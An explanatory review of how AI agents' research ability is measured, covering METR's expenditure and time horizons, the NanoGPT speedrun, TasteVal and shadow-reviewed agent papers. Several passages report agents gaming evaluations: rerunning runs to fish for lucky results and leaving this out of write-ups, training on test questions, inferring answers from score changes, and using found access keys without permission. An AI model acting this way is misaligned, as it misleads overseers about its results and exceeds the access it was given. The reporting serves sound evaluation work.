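RE-Bench compares people and agents by hours worked, but a company choosing between people and an agent for a problem cares about cost. METR has therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people below that budget and less above it.

Suppose that people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and that an agent reaches 1% after spending $500 and then stops improving. People would achieve only 0.2% for $500 and would not match the agent until they had spent $2,500, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. In general, if people need *c* dollars per 1% and the agent's gain levels off at *g*%, the horizon is *c* × *g*, provided that the agent levels off before it has spent that much. An agent that kept improving as cheaply as people at every budget would have no horizon.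 If it did so across all of AI research, that research would be automated by many definitions.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR started six models from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days.

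GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing, so their horizons are zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at $3,300. In total, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. METR estimated that people had put about $250,000 worth of labor into the contest, so the agents' contribution was small by comparison.

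The human cost of $2,500 per 1% is the weakest part of the calculation. METR based it on interviews with two leading contestants and on an AI model's estimates of how long each contribution took. The contestants reported an average of 24 hours for each of six contributions, which together improved the time by 9.8%. That comes to about 15 hours per 1%, or $2,200 at $150 an hour. But the estimate leaves out around 500 hours that one of them spent thinking and talking about ideas over 18 contributions. Spread evenly, those would more than double the hours per contribution.

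METR also left out what people spent on computing, although running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Both omissions understate the cost of human work and therefore the agents' horizons. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400 if the true human cost is $10,000 per 1%, but $120 if it is $1,000. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, though the top two switch places at the lowest human cost.

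Other features of the experiment favor the agents. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The maintainer liked some of the changes, including a better way to load data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its own training logs, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

Results from one contest may not apply to another. Claude Fable 5 beat the record for training a small image-recognition model by 7.6%, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. People had worked less hard on that record, which probably left larger gains to find. The newer model was also better, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not beat the same record.

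### Noise, overfitting and rule-breaking

An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best one will seem to make progress even if none of them works. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants in the NanoGPT experiment. If all of them were useless and measured training times varied randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.3%, the fastest would usually be about three standard deviations faster than average. It would look like a 0.9% improvement, nearly as large as GPT-5.5's real gain.

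Rerunning the winner exposes this kind of error. METR reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, and all of the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Accepted human records can also be too favorable. In a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, the leaderboard lists one entry at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 steps to pass a check by the AI company Prime Intellect. This 1.2% difference is about the size of the improvements that agents found in METR's experiment.

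Agents can also exploit noise knowingly. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye note that a researcher who has to check every claim saves much less time by using an agent.

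Overfitting is harder to detect because the measured gain is real but depends on quirks of the test. In the NanoGPT experiment, GPT-5.5 stopped training part of the model once the model's error was within about 0.001 of the contest's target. This saves time in reaching that target but may be useless or harmful in ordinary training. Rerunning the same test will confirm the gain, so only a test under different conditions can reveal the overfitting.

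Agents in PostTrainBench sometimes broke the rules by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they came across to generate data without permission. An AI judge looked for violations, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. Cheating therefore lowers an agent's average if the judge catches it and raises it otherwise, so the ranking depends partly on the judge's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that standard test software could be manipulated on all six of their tasks, and built a stricter version.

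Better models do not necessarily cheat less. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Sol's result on METR's software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Higher scores from a newer generation of models could therefore be partly due to more undetected cheating.

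### Whether a winning method works elsewhere

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents far outperformed people at research on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. This problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the weak model taught the strong one which of two chat responses was better. Anthropic then tested whether the result carried over to a real product.

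The metric was the performance gap recovered, or

(trained student − teacher)/(student at its best − teacher).

In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, AI agents looked for better ways to train a student model using a less accurate teacher. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's potential accuracy that the training closes. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

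The contest was less even than the number of days suggests. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day would put in 112 hours in a week. The agents also shared their findings in a forum. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and without these differences they soon settled on the same ideas. This agrees with the evidence from MLE-bench that better agents try more varied ideas. But some of the variety came from the people who wrote the starting directions.

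The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems that the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on computer code. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that when Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sells, the improvement was 0.5 points and not statistically significant. The agents had developed the method on two small open models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. It also says it tried only one simple way of measuring the effect on Sonnet 4.

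The failure means that a score of 0.97 in the experiment was almost no guide to the benefit for a real product. A forecaster who treated the agents' fourfold lead over the researchers as a fourfold gain in useful research would have been badly wrong. The agents may still have found something of value, because the mathematics result is hard to explain if the method fits only the original chat data, and many human ideas that work on small models also fail on large ones.

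The agents also took shortcuts. One ignored the weak teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics problem, which was usually right. Another worked out the test's correct answers from changes in its score. Anthropic found these cases, but each new type of problem allows new shortcuts that its designers may not foresee.

Anthropic's fuller report concludes that automated research is already practical on problems whose results a program can grade, and that the main bottleneck is now designing metrics that agents can score well on without overfitting. In a follow-up, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained models to do better on several public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. Using several tests makes it harder to succeed through the quirks of any one test, but not through quirks they share.

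If designing metrics is the bottleneck, a self-improving system would eventually have to design them too. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three hours and a limited budget to design a cheap test of at least 100 questions that ranks AI models the way 14 established benchmarks do. The agents could see results from only six of those benchmarks. The best tests ordered about 75% of model pairs the same way the 14 benchmarks did. Random ordering would match 50%, and no test could match more than 91%, because the benchmarks rank some models differently from one another.

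Claude Fable 5.1's test was the best at reproducing scores on the visible benchmarks, but not on the hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that success on visible benchmarks need not carry over to hidden ones. However, their results don't point to widespread overfitting, since five of the eight tests with complete results reproduced the hidden scores better than the visible ones. Each agent made only one attempt, so the ranking could easily change on a second try.

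For a simple human-designed comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew 120 questions at random from public sources, with a fixed number from each. On the same set of models, only four of the eight agent-designed tests ordered pairs of them better than this sample. People had also chosen the 14 benchmarks that defined success. Where no such standard exists, someone has to judge the research itself, as experts did in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

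## Tests of research judgment

When an agent does badly at AI research, its final score doesn't show whether it chose poor experiments or wrote poor code. Forecasters need to know which, because the two skills may improve at different rates. Models can practice coding much faster than they can practice choosing experiments. Badly chosen experiments also use processor time that could have gone to better ones.

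Most tests of research judgment have required models to rank finished papers or match ideas with papers that later did well. Anthropic's TASTE has models judge proposals in advance, but it scores their verdicts against experts' preferences, so a model that rightly disagreed with the experts would lose points. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) let models choose experiments, had another agent run them, and scored the results.

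### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task and the data and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Before the Coder starts, another AI model checks each description to ensure the Researcher isn't leaving research decisions to the Coder.

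Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret to prevent contamination, but they published a similar, unused one. The Researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language weighted equally. The collection has 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. In an equal split, each language would get about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would see the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition helps, and how to filter out menus, spam and machine translations without throwing away scarce text.

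A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking uses no processor time. The Researcher can check its progress with its scores on a validation set, but its final result is its score on a hidden test set.

For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model that matches the baseline has therefore done as well as the best of a small group of specialists, which is harder than matching a typical specialist.

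The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the processor time the expert baseline takes to reach a given score divided by the time the model takes to reach it. That score is the worse of their two final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert had reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 on two tasks average to 1.

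A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same processor. It doesn't mean that a company could manage with half as many processors, because running experiments one after another, rather than side by side, lets a researcher learn from each result before starting the next experiment.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models and beat the experts, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide mostly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result.

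An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including salary, so models might do even better with an expert's budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and its runs cost 53% more, but the interval for the gain in the multiplier includes zero.

Splitting the work could have held models back, because the Researcher never sees the code. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 work as a single agent. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, a difference well within the noise.

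### One set of runs, two trends

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of how long each run took, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's result scores 1. But leading models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change of pace in December 2025.

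Diminishing returns can explain how the same runs produce both trends. The table describes a hypothetical expert whose score rises quickly at first and then slowly. For each score, it gives the compute multiplier of a model that ends its 40 hours with that score.

| Model's final score | When the expert had reached it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 hour | 0.025 |
| 0.40 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
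| 0.87 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1 |

Raising a model's final score from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles its compute multiplier, but so does raising it from 0.87 to 1.00, an increase of only 15%. If final scores grow at a steady rate, the compute multiplier will therefore start to grow faster when models reach the flat part of the expert's curve.

The real trends fit this pattern. Before December 2025, both measures doubled in about 14 months. Since then, the final score has risen about 15% for each doubling of the compute multiplier (2^(3.0/14.6) ≈ 1.15). The actual calculation is more complicated, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare older models with GPT-4 and some newer ones with Opus 5.0 before converting the results to the expert scale. But diminishing returns affect those comparisons too.

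The scale doesn't account for all of the improvement. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after the thirtieth hour of processor time, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Older models often stopped trying new approaches after their first working solution and spent the rest of the time adjusting settings.

Which trend a forecaster should use depends on the question. If experiments limit the pace of research at an AI company, getting each result in half the time is as good as having processors twice as fast, so the compute multiplier is the right input and the one forecasting models need. Final scores are more relevant to whether AI will find things that experts would not. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that different tasks, a different time budget, a better Coder or stronger experts could change the 3.0-month figure.

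### Known methods and clear scores

Models did well on TasteVal by using known methods skillfully. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts. None of the submissions contained an invented part, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

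The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a known part. The short tasks and the use of only one processor may therefore explain the lack of inventions as much as the models' abilities do.

The models' handling of noise was a clearer weakness. The best experts first repeated a training run to see how much the result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

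TasteVal's scores are also unusually helpful. TasteVal supplies a metric that has little noise and typically takes less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers often have to work out for themselves what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the metric and the validation data for four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. No expert worked without the metric, so the experts might have slowed down just as much. Both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run, though Opus 4.5 mostly took its test questions from its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

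Quick, clear scores may also explain why models were better at predicting experimental results on TasteVal than on SciPredict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments. The simplest guess is that an experiment will score the same as the previous one. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of that guess and the smallest error that random variation allows. They had the help of scores from earlier experiments in the same run, which SciPredict does not provide.

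### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no metric to improve. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data tables given to a certain kind of model have changed in character, which can make its predictions unreliable. The agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. Some of the original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

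For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, processor time for experiments and full web access. The reviewers rejected both papers.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents handled the engineering well enough. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing processors and used hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators before the runs, and nine of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

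The agent ran into trouble when early experiments failed. In the project on tables, it tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had about 110 hours left but spent them on a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

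AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

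Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent results, although agents on automatically scored tests often exploit the metric. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

To find out whether the agent software was to blame, the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool. This agent did better in that it used real data, but its experiments were again too small and it found nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

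Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The recurring mistakes are better evidence than the number of failures because they appeared with two models and two kinds of software.

The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. In AI as Normal Technology, the team says it would like to include collaborators who disagree with it in future tests. These biases would matter more if the papers had been borderline. A reader who distrusts Nguyen's taste can still see that a few failed attempts don't prove a method impossible.

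A more serious gap is that no human team was given the same questions and six days to answer them. The original research took months, and NeurIPS rejects many competent papers. When the conference had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers. A score of 1 out of 6 is well below borderline, but a skilled person with a six-day deadline might not have produced an acceptable paper either. The agents also had to submit something, so they could not just report that they had failed.

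### Judging ideas and choosing them

METR has also started to test judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models and new time-horizon estimates. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

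The goal on EvalResearchBench was only to reproduce existing rankings, while METR's researchers wanted designs they could use. No program can score whether a design is useful to them. A verdict of "not useful" also doesn't show how close the best designs came, so METR's task will be a poor measure of progress until some designs pass.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task tests whether models can tell good reasoning from bad when no experiment can settle the matter, though its subject is far from AI research. The reference scores presumably also come from people, which may give human scorers an advantage.

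In the largest study of what agents do when they choose their own projects, people set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and wrote 936 papers. Times Higher Education reports that more than 40 researchers, from institutions including MIT and Stanford, followed the agents for 12 weeks. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for rigor and clarity, and the human papers scored higher for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. The agents tended to study small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

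The agents' lead in rigor is doubtful. At least some of the ratings came from language models that read only the text of the papers, and the researchers found that such reviews missed errors that running the code revealed. The novelty gap is too wide to dismiss, but selection may exaggerate it, because people often abandon a dull project before it becomes a preprint, whereas each agent typically took a single study through to publication.

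Even so, 20% is well above the zero inventions on TasteVal. The definitions differ, because this study counted a new problem setting as new, while TasteVal's Researchers could not change the problem.

### Why the results differ

Opus 4.8 took both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. Its compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal (95% interval 0.45 to 1.78) puts it close to the best expert attempts, but it also wrote both of the papers rejected in the shadow evaluations. Most of the contrast between the two tests must therefore come from the work itself or from the standard the judges applied, rather than from the age of the models. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model that attempted the unpublished questions and might write a better paper, but its TasteVal score is weak evidence that it would.

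Feedback is probably part of the explanation. A Researcher on TasteVal soon learns whether an idea worked, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had only their own experiments and the opinions of AI reviewers. The TasteVal runs without a metric come closest to isolating this difference, because they used the same models and underlying problems as the runs with one. Compute multipliers fell by about half. That estimate is imprecise, and it measures the effect of having no score at all. Nobody has yet tested the effect of waiting months for one.

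In the shadow evaluations, agents made poor decisions even though people supplied the questions and the agents' first ideas were reasonable. Their worst decisions were about which data to use, how large an experiment to run and when to give up on an approach. In the study of 936 papers, the agents had much more freedom and mostly chose unambitious projects. But no study has given some agents a problem and let otherwise identical agents choose their own, so the effect of choosing the problem can't be separated from differences in models, budgets and graders.

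The difference in standards could be the largest factor. TasteVal compares a model with what a specialist achieved in 40 hours of processor time, mostly by combining known methods. Many of these solutions might not have made acceptable conference papers. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations expected the kind of original research that takes months. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would help measure how quickly agents are approaching the publication standard. To find out how much of the agents' failure is due to the deadline, someone would have to give human researchers the same questions and six days to answer them.

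## Task length as a common measure of capability

A compute multiplier of 2.3, a reviewer's score of 2 out of 6 and 96.3% on GPQA Diamond have no common unit. METR's time horizon is meant to provide one. It rates an AI model by the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and its chart of time horizons against model release dates became one of the best-known charts in AI.

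A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. The model itself usually needs less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

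### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on the tasks, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in 30 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

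An agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and human reviewers examine any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by exp(*β*). The average slope on METR's original tasks was about 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8.

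Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the task length must be halved ln 4/0.6 ≈ 2.3 times. This gives an 80% horizon of 120/2^2.3, or about 24 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds.

The logistic curve is a standard choice, but the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out a plausible alternative. If a long task is a chain of steps that each carry the same risk of failure, the chance of success is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). With the same 50% horizon of 120 minutes, the 80% horizon becomes 39 minutes instead of 24. The two curves differ far more on long tasks. For a 16-hour task, the logistic curve gives a 14% chance of success and Ord's gives 0.4%.

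A 50% success rate also combines tasks that a model always fails with tasks that it fails only some of the time. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two versions and several doubling times

The original suite had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. They came from RE-Bench, a larger collection of software tasks called HCAST, and a set of very short tasks written for the suite. On this suite, the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the original.

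METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite and compared the trends. For the trend covering the longest period, it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 196 days, horizons become 3.6 times as long in a year. With a doubling time of 109 days they grow tenfold, and with 89 days about 17-fold. Any extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting year, and to a smaller but still important degree on the choice of tasks.

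The trend is faster on the new suite because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. No natural population of "all software tasks" exists to sample at random, so any new version of the suite can change the trend somewhat.

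New testing software also changed some estimates. When METR reran five models on the old tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the one for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. These changes were well within the confidence intervals, which are very wide. For example, the version 1.1 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

### When models outgrew the tasks

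To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and by February 2026 it had too few. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% point at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

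In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its task-length measurements. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* says the model completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of the test's range. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The human data were also weakest for the longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26.

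Some agents were already doing much longer jobs outside the suite. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs have unusually clear specifications, and the results were imperfect, but they were better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. The essay predicted that METR might struggle to build software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of the year.

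One workaround is to infer horizons from other benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such an estimate assumes that the relation holds beyond the range where METR could check it, so it can't show whether progress on long tasks has sped up or slowed down relative to progress on other tests.

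The update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20 instead extends the suite with more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, though judgment lags behind coding. The longer tasks should make it easier to tell strong models apart, but timing people is still difficult. At $150 an hour, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and a reliable average requires several attempts.

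### How errors in human times affect the trend

METR's original analysis treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The confidence intervals for horizons became 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

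The doubling time is stable because errors that affect all tasks equally cancel out. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, models with horizons of two and four hours really have horizons of one and two hours, which are still one doubling apart. But such errors do change the horizons themselves. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

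METR calculates a task's length by averaging the times of only the successful human attempts, so a task that half of the people fail can have the same length as one that everyone completes. Counting the failed attempts raised the estimated time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Errors that grow with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one such error, which would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, making the newest models' horizons too low and the published doubling time too long.

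The motivation of the people tested could have the opposite effect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a different kind of horizon, based on where an AI model's success curve crosses the human one. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with the people in METR's existing results, so the calculation can give a horizon of more than 800,000 years. If better-paid people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes. When two curves are almost parallel, a small shift in either moves the crossing point a long way. The estimated date at which AI matches people moved much less, from early to late 2026. METR's own 50% horizon doesn't use a crossing point and is much less sensitive to such shifts, but it depends on the same human results.

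### Knowledge tests expressed in minutes

In principle, researchers can estimate a model's time horizon on any test if they know how long people take to answer its questions. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score, adjusting for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

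On GPQA, competition mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own tasks, leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and the horizons doubled every two to six months. On tests of using a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured with a different method, improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

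The results support the claim that rapid growth isn't limited to METR's software tasks. They are much weaker evidence that an hour means the same thing on each test. If every question on an exam takes an expert 30 minutes, and a model scores 90% after correction for guessing, a slope of 0.6 gives it a horizon of 380 minutes. A score of 95% raises the horizon to 900 minutes, though the exam still contains no question longer than half an hour. METR acknowledges that many of its horizons are extrapolations of this kind.

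The slope can also become so shallow that success barely falls with task length. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on questions that take people longer, but the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Once a model answers almost everything correctly, its few remaining errors may have more to do with faulty answer keys or obscure facts than with length. METR proposed a further analysis to test whether answer-key errors were the cause. METR excluded individual models with a slope below 0.25 because task length predicts their success too weakly for a horizon to have a clear meaning.

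The problem also affects benchmarks that are not saturated, such as video tests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the video to find the answer. Video length is therefore a poor substitute for the time a person needs to answer, and METR excluded these tests from its main comparison.

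A model that can answer a two-hour science question may be unable to do a two-hour research task, even if its horizons on GPQA and on software are similar. A person may spend most of the two hours on the science question looking up or working out something that the model remembers from training. A long software task consists of steps that depend on each other, and the model has to notice and repair its own mistakes. Models with a great deal of knowledge still had horizons of only a few minutes or less on computer-use tasks that required clicking through a website.

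In METR's comparison, growth rates carry over between domains better than levels do, but METR gives two reasons for caution in using the rise in knowledge scores to estimate the pace of progress elsewhere. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and designers may choose subjects in which they expect AI to improve soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly absent from the nine benchmarks.

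### Whether every doubling is the same size

A straight line on METR's chart suggests steady improvement only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this with results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It replaces METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's horizon estimates were also better at predicting results held out of the fit.

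Leading models crossed most of the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes. Part of the apparent speed-up in that period may therefore come from the tasks, but this effect can't account for all of the rapid growth since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later. Both are above the flat stretch, and the increase amounts to a doubling every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months.

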